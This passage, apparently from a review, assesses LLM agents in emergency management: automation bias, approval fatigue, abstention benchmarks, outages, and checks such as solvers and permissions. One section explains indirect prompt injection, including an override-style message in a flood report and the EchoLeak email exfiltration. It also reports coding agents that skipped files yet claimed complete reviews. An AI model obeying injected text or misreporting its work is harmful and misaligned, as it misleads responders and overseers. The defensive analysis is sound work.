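| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The model gives a rough estimate of r from these results. If the radiologists would have done no better alone than they did with correct suggestions, r was at most about 75 percent for the inexperienced group and 45 percent for the very experienced group. Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases that came with wrong suggestions.

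The suggestions were simulated, and a hospital would hardly tolerate a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The exact figures therefore don't transfer to an emergency service, but the order of events might. A county could try out an agent in a quiet spring, when nearly all its maps are right, and the trust staff build up then could carry over to the first bad flood.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of LLM advice to doctors used written cases or structured tasks. In an emergency, unlike in a written case, a duty officer can phone the care home to check a fact. This could help her judge the advice, but the facts may change during the call.

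### Approving one request after another

The best field data on approval come from software development. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of its requests to run a command. This figure alone does not prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

In one experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

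Approval fatigue could explain the fall, but testers who got through 50 requests may also have been quicker and less careful from the start. The test environment put none of the testers' own projects at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a dispatcher would. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that people review badly, because it published the figures to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

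Users approve whole plans less readily, rejecting 39 percent of those the agent presents. Some may prefer a different plan, but the contrast suggests that people pay more attention to a rare request about something they understand. An emergency service might therefore get a better review by asking the officer to approve one evacuation plan instead of 40 map queries.

Frequent permission requests can also lead people to turn off the checks. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

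### Alerts that dispatchers ignored

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether alerts from cardiac arrest detection software helped dispatchers in Copenhagen. The trial, which ran from September 2018 to December 2019, did not involve an LLM agent, but its participants were dispatchers on real emergency calls.

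A machine-learning model analysed each call as it happened and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability crossed a threshold, the software randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. Dispatchers who saw an alert could ignore it or follow it by immediately sending an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor.

The main analysis covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 percent of the 318 arrests with a visible alert and 90.5 percent of the 336 with a suppressed one, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.15). They were no faster with the alert. In 22 calls, the dispatcher saw a correct alert and still did not recognise the arrest. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

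Dispatchers had some reason to doubt the alerts, because about 82 percent were false. The software caught 85.0 percent of cardiac arrests overall, against 77.5 percent for dispatchers, but it did so by flagging many more calls. It also gave no explanation for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes. The trial does not show whether the false alerts or the lack of explanation caused dispatchers to ignore correct alerts.

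Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if dispatchers in the two groups had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7 percent. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. The increase is small partly because dispatchers had already sent a full cardiac-arrest response to nearly two-thirds of the calls with false alerts. Many services might accept it, because a dispatcher who recognises an arrest can tell the caller how to start chest compressions. But the patient may still die, and the extra ambulances would be unavailable to other callers.

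This is good evidence that a correct alert may not change what dispatchers do. It is weaker evidence about LLM agents, because a written proposal with reasons may persuade people more than an unexplained alert.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a capable LLM. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with an LLM and 74 percent for those without one. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have rejected good answers, and others may not have asked the questions that would have produced them.

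### Long tool chains, fluent prose and time pressure

Most participants in these studies had to judge one answer at a time. An agent's proposal is harder to judge because it rests on many steps. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. To check the line "Alder House by Hill Road, 12 minutes", the duty officer would have to open the route, then the road network, the flood map and the radar image to find that the image dates from 6:10. She might do this for one line but not for 20, because the agent would save her no time if she repeated all of its work.

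Fluent prose may make this worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident, polished language increases automation bias, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly. LLMs also tend to mirror a user's beliefs instead of correcting them, according to *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025). If the officer asks, "Station Road is fine for the minibus, isn't it?", the agent may agree, and she may then treat its answer as a second opinion.

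Clear writing can also make an omission harder to notice. For an October 2026 report by Grist, the disaster researcher Jeannette Sutton asked an LLM from the start-up EM1 to improve a real flood alert from New Mexico. The original had a spelling mistake and did not make clear who had sent it or who had to leave. The new version corrected these faults and left blanks for the location and the evacuation area. But where the original said that a local park was open, it also mentioned RVs, while the new version mentioned only people and pets. Somebody who reads only the new version has no reason to suspect an omission, and a family living in an RV might not know where to take it.

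Time pressure can make people rely too much or too little on advice, depending on when the advice arrives. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews two experiments on this. In one, by Rastogi and colleagues, people saw an AI prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In the other, by Cao and colleagues, people first made their own decision, and those with more time were more willing to accept the AI's recommendation. People in a hurry seem to stick with whatever came first. A duty officer who reads the agent's plan first could therefore accept its mistakes, while one who has already chosen a route might ignore a good correction. The participants in these experiments were not experts, and the tasks included predicting students' grades and estimating counts.

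Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers 12 simulated cases of injured children and limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Participants made more correct decisions with an AI summary and recommendation than without AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve decisions compared with no AI, but there was also no significant difference between the summary alone and the summary with a recommendation.

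The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many participants had already formed a view, so it often prompted them to check their thinking. This is encouraging evidence that AI advice can help experts in a hurry. But the study used a simulated AI, and an average improvement can hide harm in cases where the recommendation was wrong.

### A storm graphic from a chatbot

In October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm, a county emergency manager published a graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the Alabama coast. He had made it with an AI chatbot, and it was inaccurate. Grist heard about the case from Laura Myers, director of the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, who had heard about it from a meteorologist. Grist does not name the county, describe the errors or report that anyone was harmed.

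The tool was a chatbot, not an agent. A person asked it for a picture and published the result himself, so the case is evidence about how people handle wrong output but provides little evidence about what software does when it can act alone.

Myers said that the manager wanted people to focus on the risk in his county and that the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do". In the model, r was probably high, because the picture suited his purpose and so he had little reason to reject it. If he was not trained in meteorology, h was also low, because he could not have corrected the graphic without help even if he had doubted it. A call to a forecaster would probably have revealed the mistake. If so, this was overreliance, but Grist does not report whether he tried to check the graphic.

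Experts can publish mistakes like this too. In January 2026, the National Weather Service's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast map with two nonexistent Idaho towns, "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". The agency confirmed to Mellen (*‘Whata Bod’*) that a local office had used AI to make the map. Forecasters who cover the region could have spotted the names at once, so most likely nobody looked closely.

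The origin of a third faulty map, from May 2026, is uncertain. *Is it AI?* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that DeKalb County in Georgia sent out a map of suspected arsons with roads in the wrong places. Two experts thought AI might have made it, but the interim fire chief believed someone had taken it from Google. One of the experts, Pascal Van Hentenryck of Georgia Tech, asked Microsoft's Copilot chatbot for a similar map and got a very convincing picture with similar mistakes. He said people tend to trust an annotated map because it looks like a person's work.

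Most emergency management agencies don't allow staff to use generative AI, according to Grist, but the experts it interviewed were certain that many emergency managers use chatbots anyway, some through personal accounts. An agency that doesn't know its staff are using a chatbot can't review the output.

The caution emergency managers express about AI in a workshop is a poor guide to how they will act in an emergency. In workshops described in *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, most American participants were wary of AI, and some worried about accuracy and overreliance. But UC Merced's *Study* reports that participants in simulated drone strikes trusted AI too much, even though they took the task seriously and wanted to avoid killing innocent people.

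### Is a final sign-off empty?

Ye and colleagues describe a common design for supervised medical agents, in which the agent gathers earlier results, drafts an order and queues it for a person to sign. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that this kind of approval can be nearly worthless. She writes about military targeting, where an LLM agent might combine data from many sensors before a person approves a strike.

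Her minimum condition for human judgement is that it must form a meaningful part of the explanation for an outcome. She argues that the intention behind the mission and the data that identified the target mainly explain a strike. If an agent chose which sensors to consult, decided which reports to rely on and broke the commander's goal into smaller goals, it shaped both, and the person who approves the strike is judging the agent's selection.

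Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the murder scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. She charges an innocent man. She signed the papers, but the officer's omission is the main explanation for the mistake.

The draft alert left out Birch Court, which is a close parallel. In the model, r is almost 1 for an omission like this, however careful the duty officer is, because the draft contains nothing for her to reject.

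Davidovic also argues that people can't monitor the agent's reasoning as it happens, because it processes too much for anyone to follow. She says the monitor would have to be another AI, which would make its own interpretations. She therefore calls nominal sign-off "window-dressing" that distracts from better protections.

Davidovic's argument is strong for omissions but would go too far if applied to emergency sign-offs in general, which she does not do. The prosecutor in her example depends on the police for evidence, whereas a duty officer can hear crews on the radio and phone the care homes. Approval also serves a different purpose. Davidovic notes that people want human judgement in warfare for reasons including responsibility and human dignity as well as safety. An emergency service mostly wants fewer people to get hurt, so it can measure how many wrong alerts its officers stop. Requiring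 approval is worthwhile if officers stop half of the wrong alerts, even if the agent's choices explain most of the outcome.

Supporters of human review reply that better displays, training and more time can restore judgement. The best evidence that displays help is a trial that followed the one by Qazi and colleagues. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic-light colour. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these cues (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

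The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light also added new evidence, because it averaged ratings from three LLMs of different families. It would probably still show green if all three relied on the same wrong flood map.

*From Text to Trust* (2025) also found that carefully choosing which LLM-written analyses to show people led them to rely on AI more appropriately when predicting incomes and reoffending. But Mastrianni and colleagues cite some studies in which explanations reduced overreliance and others in which they increased it.

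Training alone is not enough. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had 20 hours of it and still did worse with wrong advice, though the trial had no untrained group, so we don't know whether they would have done even worse without it. Mastrianni and colleagues report that making people decide for themselves before they see the AI's advice can make them accept less of it, whether it is right or wrong. If the agent is usually more accurate than the officer, this could make her decisions worse.

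These remedies can restore the officer's judgement about what is on the screen. To notice an omission, as the EU's oversight rules expect her to, she also needs to see what the agent considered and left out. If the draft listed Birch Court as 60 metres outside the limit, based on an image three and a half hours old, she would have a reason to ask a crew where the water is now.

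## What happens when data are missing, networks fail or reports are false?

An agent can flag Birch Court as a doubtful case only if some step in its loop detects that a 6:10 image can't show where the water is at 9:40. Disasters often leave agents with outdated data like this. They also cut network connections and produce mistaken or dishonest reports.

### When the data can't answer the question

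Angelidis and colleagues list several physical reasons why satellite data may not contain the answer. The table shows how five of them apply to the flooded night.

| Problem | Example | False answer it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud or smoke hides the ground | Cloud covers the east bank in an optical image | The east bank is dry |
| No satellite has passed since the event | The newest image is from the day before | Every road is open |
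| The resolution is too coarse | Each pixel covers 10 by 10 metres | No cars are stranded on Station Road |
| The sensor can't observe the subject | An optical camera passes over at night | Nothing has changed |
| The data are old | The flood map rests on the 6:10 image | Birch Court is outside the limit |

In all five cases, the tools can run without an error message. A car covers about 8 of the 100 square metres in one of those pixels, so a search for cars will find none.

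Some of the danger comes from how software stores missing data. If a program writes 0 for both dry ground and ground hidden by cloud, an agent counting flooded buildings will find none in either place. The map needs a separate value for unseen ground, and every later tool has to preserve that value.

An LLM may also fill a gap in the data with what it learned in training, which can be out of date. *GeoBenchX* (Krechetova and Kochedykov, 2025) tested LLMs on map-making and spatial analysis and found that some errors came from outdated knowledge, such as the membership of the BRICS group of countries before it expanded in 2024. In a flood, an agent could recommend a route over a bridge that the county demolished last year.

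### Abstention and calibration

An agent abstains when it says that it can't answer from the data it has. "I can't say" alone is of little use to a duty officer, who needs to know what information is missing and how to get it, as in "No image since 6:10 covers Hill Road, and a crew could check it."

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. A common measure sorts N answers into groups by stated confidence:

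E = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, a_b is the share that were right, and c_b is the average stated confidence. Suppose an agent judges whether 100 roads are open. It gives 60 answers with 90 percent confidence and gets 45 of them right, which is 75 percent. It gives the other 40 with 60 percent confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60 percent and matches its stated confidence. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

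An agent's confidence scores can have a low calibration error without being useful. If an agent is right 70 percent of the time and reports 70 percent confidence in every answer, its calibration error is zero, but the officer still can't tell which answers to check.

Calibration matters because it allows a service to set a rule for when the agent should answer. Let W be the harm done by a wrong answer and A the cost of an abstention, such as the time for a phone call. If p is the chance that the answer is right, answering is worthwhile when

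p > 1 − A / W

If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as an abstention, the agent should answer only when its answer has more than a 95 percent chance of being right. If the agent is overconfident, and only 75 percent of the answers it rates at 95 percent are right, five times as many of those answers will be wrong as the service planned for.

Angelidis and colleagues argue that declining a request causes a delay of minutes, whereas a confident but wrong map can lead to deaths. This is reasonable for most maps but not for a cardiac arrest call, where a delay of minutes can also be fatal, so the threshold for declining has to differ between tasks.

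Later steps also have to preserve information about uncertainty. The same researchers suggest conformal segmentation, a method that expands a flood map to cover a larger area of possible flooding. In a simplified version, engineers take 19 past floods and measure how far they would have had to widen each map to include all the real water. They choose the 18th smallest of the 19 distances, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If the next flood resembles the earlier ones, a map widened by that distance has at least a 90 percent chance of containing all the water.

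If the distance is 80 metres, Birch Court, which is 260 metres from the mapped water, might be only 180 metres from the real water, so it belongs on the list as a possible evacuation. But the guarantee holds on average across similar floods and can fail in an exceptional one. It would also cover the hours of rising water since 6:10 only if the earlier maps were just as old when engineers compared them with the real floods.

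### Tests with unanswerable questions

Only three of the twelve benchmarks in the review by Angelidis and colleagues contain unanswerable tasks, so the evidence on abstention comes from those three. None of the twelve measures calibration.

In GeoBenchX, Krechetova and Kochedykov gave LLM agents a tool for rejecting a task. In the first version, 98 of the 202 tasks were impossible with the available data and tools. The LLM o3-mini rejected 76 percent of these but got only 21 percent of the solvable tasks right. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 50 percent of the solvable tasks right but rejected only 14 percent of the impossible ones. It made about seven tool calls on a typical impossible task, when the correct response was a single call to the rejection tool. The agents were also told not to ask for clarification, so the test can't show whether they would have asked a sensible question instead.

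*GeoNatureAgent Benchmark* (Diaz-Ireland, Prieto-Herráez and colleagues, 2026) includes questions about towns and environmental indicators that do not exist. It also includes requests for statistics from map layers that the agents could display but not analyse. *MapEval* (Dihan, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) includes 20 questions that online map data could not answer, including one about a route across Warsaw that avoids flooded roads in heavy rain.

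The table compares the most accurate agent on each benchmark with the one that abstained best. The GeoBenchX results come from a later version with 79 impossible tasks and newer models. Their accuracy figures cover only solvable tasks.

| Benchmark | Agent | Accuracy (%) | Correct abstention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoBenchX | Claude Sonnet 4 | 55 | 17 |
| GeoBenchX | o4-mini | 51 | 90 |
| GeoNatureAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.8 | 50 |
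| GeoNatureAgent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.0 | 72 |
| MapEval | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0 | 55 |
| MapEval | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.3 | 65 |

An agent that refused every task would score 100 percent in the last column, so needless refusals also matter. Angelidis and colleagues estimate that o4-mini rejected about 99 tasks, of which about 71 (72 percent) were impossible. The other 28 or so were solvable, and made up nearly a quarter of all the solvable tasks. o4-mini still balanced the two kinds of error much better than Claude Sonnet 4, which tried to answer five out of six impossible tasks.

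The GeoNatureAgent contrast is weak because the benchmark has only six such tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried each task three times and succeeded in 13 of 18 attempts (72 percent), while Claude Sonnet 4 tried each twice and succeeded in 6 of 12 (50 percent). Gemma-3-27B, the least accurate model, also reached 50 percent.

MapEval also has only 20 questions meant to be unanswerable. GPT-4o recognised three as unanswerable and GPT-4o mini recognised one, although blind guessing among four options would get about five right. People recognised only 13, no more than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so some of the questions may be less clearly unanswerable than Dihan and colleagues intended. When the map information was included in the text of the questions, Gemini's score rose to 85 percent while Claude's fell to 40. Whether an agent abstains can therefore depend on how it gets its data.

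Angelidis and colleagues conclude that accuracy doesn't predict abstention. The rank correlations are −0.25 for GeoBenchX, 0.33 for GeoNatureAgent and 0.50 for MapEval, and none is statistically significant. But with only 8 to 11 models per benchmark, a correlation would have to be above roughly 0.6 or 0.7 to reach significance, so the tests could easily miss a moderate link. The comparison between o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 is stronger evidence, because one rejects more than five times as many impossible tasks as the other even though their accuracy is almost the same.

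Retries don't teach an agent to abstain either. UnivEARTH, the set of yes-or-no questions on which self-correction added both right and wrong answers, makes this clear if one looks only at the questions the agent answered. The share of those answers that were right is called precision:

precision = right / (right + wrong)

Claude Sonnet 4.5's precision was 0.72 before the retries and 0.71 after two rounds. GPT-5 went from answering 45 percent of the questions to answering 81 percent, and its precision stayed at 0.73. All the questions had answers, so a retry that produced one was useful more often than not. But an officer would be wrong to trust an answer more because the agent had reconsidered it.

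### When the power or the network fails

Even an agent that abstains correctly is no help if nobody can connect to it. Jensen and colleagues found that 78 percent of the emergency-management AI products they counted need a continuous internet connection. Another 11 percent tolerate interruptions, and 10 percent can work fully offline. Storms and fires often bring down power lines and phone masts, so many of these products could fail when they are needed most.

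The 78 percent figure covers every kind of product, including grant-writing software that can wait until power returns. A buyer would learn more by asking what a particular response product does after ten minutes without a connection, and after a day.

Nearly nine in ten products run as cloud services on the vendor's computers, which can fail or become overloaded even when the county's own network and systems are working. Jensen and colleagues suggest asking whether those computers are in more than one region and how much uptime the vendor guarantees.

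If the software fails at night, the duty officer may be unable to reach technical support. The researchers report that 68 percent of the companies do not publicly advertise round-the-clock support. That includes about 9 percent for which they could not determine whether such support exists. Some companies may also offer it by contract without advertising it.

A partial failure can be more dangerous than a total one, because the agent keeps working. Suppose the road-closure database stops responding and the harness returns an empty list. The agent may read that as "no closures" and route the minibus from Mill Lodge down a closed road. Alerts delivered late can also do harm. If the harness queues an alert at 9:50 and the connection returns at 11:10, the alert may send people along a road that has since flooded.

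### Local models, stored data and paper

A county can prepare for an outage by keeping a small model on its own computers, but the available tests suggest that the small model would perform much worse. In Geo-OLM, replacing GPT-4o with Qwen-2.5-7B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, cut the share of completed tasks from 95.1 to 63.3 percent and the share of correct tool calls from 86.0 to 40.9 percent.

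An open model may be too large to run in a command vehicle, even though anyone can download its weights. Diaz-Ireland, Prieto-Herráez and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)*, found that the open model DeepSeek V3.2 performed almost as well as the best closed one. Its 671 billion parameters would take up about 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. Among the five open models of known size, accuracy rose steadily with size. The smallest, Gemma-3-27B, scored 15.8 percent, partly because the test software had trouble reading the format of its tool calls.

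Training a small model on the exact task can narrow the gap, as it did in *GeoDisaster*, but it did not make ResQConnect's phone model reliable. The figures from these studies measure how well small models do a task, and none comes from a run in which the researchers also cut off the data sources.

A local model also needs local data, because without a connection it can't look up tonight's road closures. The harness has to store copies of maps, registers and procedures beforehand. A stored care-home register is probably still good after two days, but a list of road closures may be wrong within the hour. Each copy needs its own expiry time, after which the agent should abstain or label the item as old. In the RAND count, 44 percent of products depend on staff or sensors to keep supplying data, so software that runs offline may still become inaccurate soon after those feeds stop.

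Paper needs no power or vendor. A printed sheet with the address and phone number of every care home near the river would have let the duty officer call Birch Court herself. It can't provide a new route, and it is only as current as its last printing. It also helps only if she still knows how to plan an evacuation by hand, which is one reason to practise without the agent. Paper seems the best of the three fallbacks for such a short, important list, while a local model is better suited to jobs such as sorting hundreds of messages, where some mistakes are tolerable.

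### Reports that conflict

Even with good data and a working network, an agent has to decide what to believe. Suppose ten people post that Mill Bridge has collapsed, and a crew nearby radios that it is standing. Before any reports arrive, the officer thinks the bridge is equally likely to have fallen or to be standing. Assume that one honest post is twice as likely to appear if the bridge has fallen as if it hasn't, and that the crew's message is 50 times as likely if the bridge is standing as if it has fallen.

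If the ten posts are independent, the odds of a collapse are

2¹⁰ / 50 ≈ 20 to 1

If all ten repeat one original post, the odds are

2¹ / 50 = 1 to 25

So the same eleven messages support opposite conclusions depending on where the posts came from. The numbers are invented, but an agent that counts messages without checking their sources will make this mistake whenever a rumour spreads. Someone who wants to mislead the agent can also easily create ten accounts.

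Requiring a second source for every report would also be a mistake, because only one resident of a cut-off street may have a working phone. The agent can pass that person's report to a dispatcher as unconfirmed, and the dispatcher can call back.

Agents usually acted on misleading background information in the ForesightSafety-SAGE tests, so they may not question false reports on their own. False reports in real emergencies may be easier or harder to spot than the misleading information in those tests.

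### When an agent takes a message for an instruction

A false report gives the agent a wrong fact, but a message can also change what the agent tries to do. An LLM receives its instructions and the material it is working on as text in the same context window, and it may treat a sentence in that material as an order. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, where the person using the agent writes the instruction, from indirect injection, where the instruction arrives in outside material such as a web page or an email.

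Indirect injection is the greater worry for emergency services because they invite messages from everyone. An agent that sorts flood reports has to read text from strangers, and someone could include instructions meant to make it rank one street first or forward other people's details. These instructions can also be in a photograph or sound recording, where a text filter will miss them. If several agents work together, the first to read the instructions may pass them on to the others.

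A frightened resident who means no harm might write, "Ignore the other reports, our street is the worst." A call-taker would understand this as a plea, but an agent could take it as an instruction and ignore the other reports. Chhabra and colleagues describe similar unintentional cases, in which unclear wording or a long conversation overrides an agent's original instructions.

In mid-2025, researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot that let a specially written email make the assistant send out confidential data without the user doing anything. An emergency operations centre that connects an assistant to its shared inbox would be open to the same kind of attack.

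Chhabra and colleagues cite a study by Lupinacci and colleagues in which 94.4 percent of the LLM agents tested were vulnerable to prompt injection, and all were vulnerable to instructions from another agent they trusted. These figures are shares of agents, not success rates for malicious messages.

Defences help less than their first tests suggest. The survey also cites research on eight defences against indirect injection. Attackers who adapted their messages to the defence succeeded 50 percent of the time, so a filter that blocks every example in a fixed test set may do far worse against someone who has studied it. All these figures date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models and defences may do better.

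Even a low success rate can be too high for a public inbox, because an attacker can keep trying. If each message has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

The damage an attacker can cause depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If the agent only sorts messages into a list, the attacker can only disrupt their order, but if it can also dispatch crews, the attacker may be able to send one away from a real emergency.

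### Languages, accents and silent districts

Honest reports can also reach the agent in a distorted form. Diaz-Ireland and colleagues included six tasks in Galician and Basque, and the nine models passed 63 percent of them on average, compared with about 42 percent of the whole test. This suggests that minority languages were not the main obstacle, but six typed questions are very little evidence. The researchers also did not report results for the same questions in Spanish, so the effect of language can't be separated from the difficulty of the tasks.

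Speech recognition can also introduce errors, and a Seattle official raised this concern about accents in 2019. If the software transcribes "Hill Lane" as "Mill Lane", the agent receives the wrong name with no sign that it may be wrong. If the software also passed on a confidence score for each word, the agent could ask the caller to spell the street name. Without those scores, a caller with an unfamiliar accent is more likely to have an ambulance sent to the wrong address, and an overall accuracy figure could hide the difference between groups of callers.

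Benchmarks can hide differences between places in the same way. MapEval covers 54 countries, but 132 of its 700 questions come from one country, and some countries have as few as six. A good average score is weak evidence of how well an agent would do in a country with six questions.

Reports that never arrive are the hardest to account for. Suppose 100 households in the town centre need help and 60 percent of them send a message, while 200 households in a valley need help but only 10 percent can send one because the phone mast is down. The agent receives 60 messages from the centre and 20 from the valley. If it ranks districts by number of messages, it will put the centre first, although twice as many households in the valley need help.

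Dividing each count by the share of households able to report gives the right totals, 100 and 200. Nobody knows those shares during a flood, but the phone company knows which masts are down. With that information, the agent could list the valley's need as unknown, and the duty officer could send someone to look.

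## Which checks catch these failures, and how much authority does the evidence support?

Sending a crew to look at a valley that no reports have come from is one of the best checks available because it produces new evidence. But it takes the crew away from other work, so an emergency service needs checks that require fewer people for most of an agent's output, and each of those misses some failures.

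### Eight checks on the flooded night

| Check | A mistake it can catch | A mistake it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Validation of tool arguments | Latitude and longitude in the wrong order | A correctly written request that names the wrong flood map |
| Solver or fixed rules | More passengers than seats | Carers whom nobody included in the problem |
| Record of each fact's source | A 9:44 note that rests on a 6:10 image | Water that the image didn't show |
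| Re-check against the original data | A list of 14 closed stretches that arrived with nine | The same missing water |
| Independent reviewer | A route that contradicts the crew's 8:30 report | An error in evidence that the agent and reviewer share |
| Permissions set by reversibility | An alert that the agent tries to send alone | A permitted booking for the wrong care home |
| Human approval | A road that the officer knows is flooded | Birch Court, which the draft leaves out |
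| Undo or compensation | A minibus booked by mistake | An alert that households have already acted on |

Wang and colleagues estimated how many of their 95 failed runs each kind of control could have reached, meaning that it would have detected the mistake and could have acted on the part of the system that contained it. An independent reviewer could have reached 74 percent of the runs, re-checking against the outside world 43 percent, source records 38 percent, human review 33 percent, and runtime rules on actions 32 percent.

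A task contract, which is not in the table, reached 67 percent. It sets the task specification, including the evidence needed, before the run starts. For the flood, it might require the list to cover every home within 200 metres of the water at the time of the alert, and carers to travel with residents.

Like the study's other annotations, these percentages are an LLM's judgements. Nobody ran the tasks again with the controls in place or measured how many good runs the controls would have blocked. Restoring a saved state would have been enough to repair 35 runs, but saved states count as reaching only one run, presumably because a saved state can't detect that anything is wrong, so another check has to trigger the restore.

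### Checks on requests and plans

Argument validation takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It can also check more than data types. For example, the harness could reject any flood map more than an hour old, which would have stopped the overlay in step 3. That rule would not catch the most common failure in DORA, using the wrong earlier map, when both maps have the same date and area.

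A check also has to cover the request that is finally sent. Wang and colleagues describe a gap in which a person approves one set of arguments and the agent then rewrites them. They propose tying the approval to the exact version the person saw. For an alert, the harness could compute a fingerprint of the approved text, area and recipients, and refuse to send anything with a different fingerprint. If the agent redrew the evacuation area after the officer had approved it, the alert would go back to her for approval.

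The same reasoning applies whenever one check follows another. Testing the 9:50 route plan does not help if the drivers receive the 9:55 version.

Solvers are useful because LLMs have been poor at problems with many interacting constraints. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (Li, An and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 had to find paths for eight robots at once. It succeeded 20 percent of the time on a map of rooms and never in a maze, and the researchers needed hybrid designs with external checkers to handle larger problems. Newer models may do much better than GPT-4, which is now old, but a solver's answer still satisfies every constraint it was given.

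On the flooded night, including two carers for Mill Lodge would have brought the total to 20 passengers for 18 minibus seats. A solver required to include the carers would have added a trip or reported that no plan fits, and either result would have shown the officer that another vehicle was needed. The harness could list the constraints in plain language so that the care-home manager can spot any that are missing. This check is only a suggestion, and no published trial has measured how many bad emergency allocations a solver prevents.

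### Checks on facts

A source record states where a stored fact came from, when someone observed it, how certain it is and which conclusions depend on it. When the crew reports water on Station Road, the harness can follow the links from F-118 to the road network, the routes and both agents' notes, and mark them as doubtful. Wang and colleagues proposed source records but did not test them. They judged these records the most direct control in 20 of the 95 runs, more than any other control, mostly because a rule against storing facts without a source would have rejected information the agents had made up.

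Angelidis and colleagues propose scoring these records by what they call evidence validity. Software repeats the work behind each claim using the cited images, tools and settings, then calculates the share of claims that come out the same within the service's tolerance. If 19 of a draft's 20 claims come out the same, its evidence validity is 95 percent. An advantage of the score is that it needs no LLM judge. But rerunning the same water-detection program on R-118 would reproduce F-118 exactly, including its omission of the estate, so F-118 would score 100 percent despite being wrong. Re-checking against the original data finds only mistakes introduced after the observation, such as a shortened list or a wrong date.

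The harness should run these checks itself, because agents are unreliable at deciding when to check again. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted faults in tool results. Agents flagged an explicit error message in 91 percent of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59 percent. Wang and colleagues also cite a study in which coding agents, in 68 percent of runs, skipped files they had been asked to review. In 80 percent of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not disclose the skipped files.

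An independent reviewer can be a person or another model. Asking the same model to reconsider without new information may leave its reasoning no better, or make it worse. A reviewer's overall accuracy is also a misleading measure. Suppose ten of 100 evacuation plans are wrong, and a reviewer approves all 90 good plans and catches four of the bad ones. It is right about 94 plans, but it has missed 60 percent of the mistakes, and six of the 96 plans it approves are still wrong. The service needs to know how often the reviewer accepts this agent's actual errors:

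share of all plans that are wrong and approved = Pr(wrong) × Pr(approved | wrong) = 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06

### Permissions, approval and undo

Permissions work best when they are enforced outside the model. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (Zhao, Foo and colleagues, 2025) treats mandatory approval and interruption as constraints that an agent can't bypass. An agent can ignore a prompt instruction to "ask before sending alerts", but it can't send alerts through a login that lacks permission to send them.

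As an illustration, the agent on the flooded night could read maps and write drafts freely. It could also reserve one vehicle for 15 minutes, after which the booking would lapse unless the officer confirmed it. Dispatches would need one person's approval, and alerts would need two people to approve the final request. These limits should be hard to loosen. Progent, a system described by Wang and colleagues, can narrow an agent's privileges automatically but needs approval to widen them.

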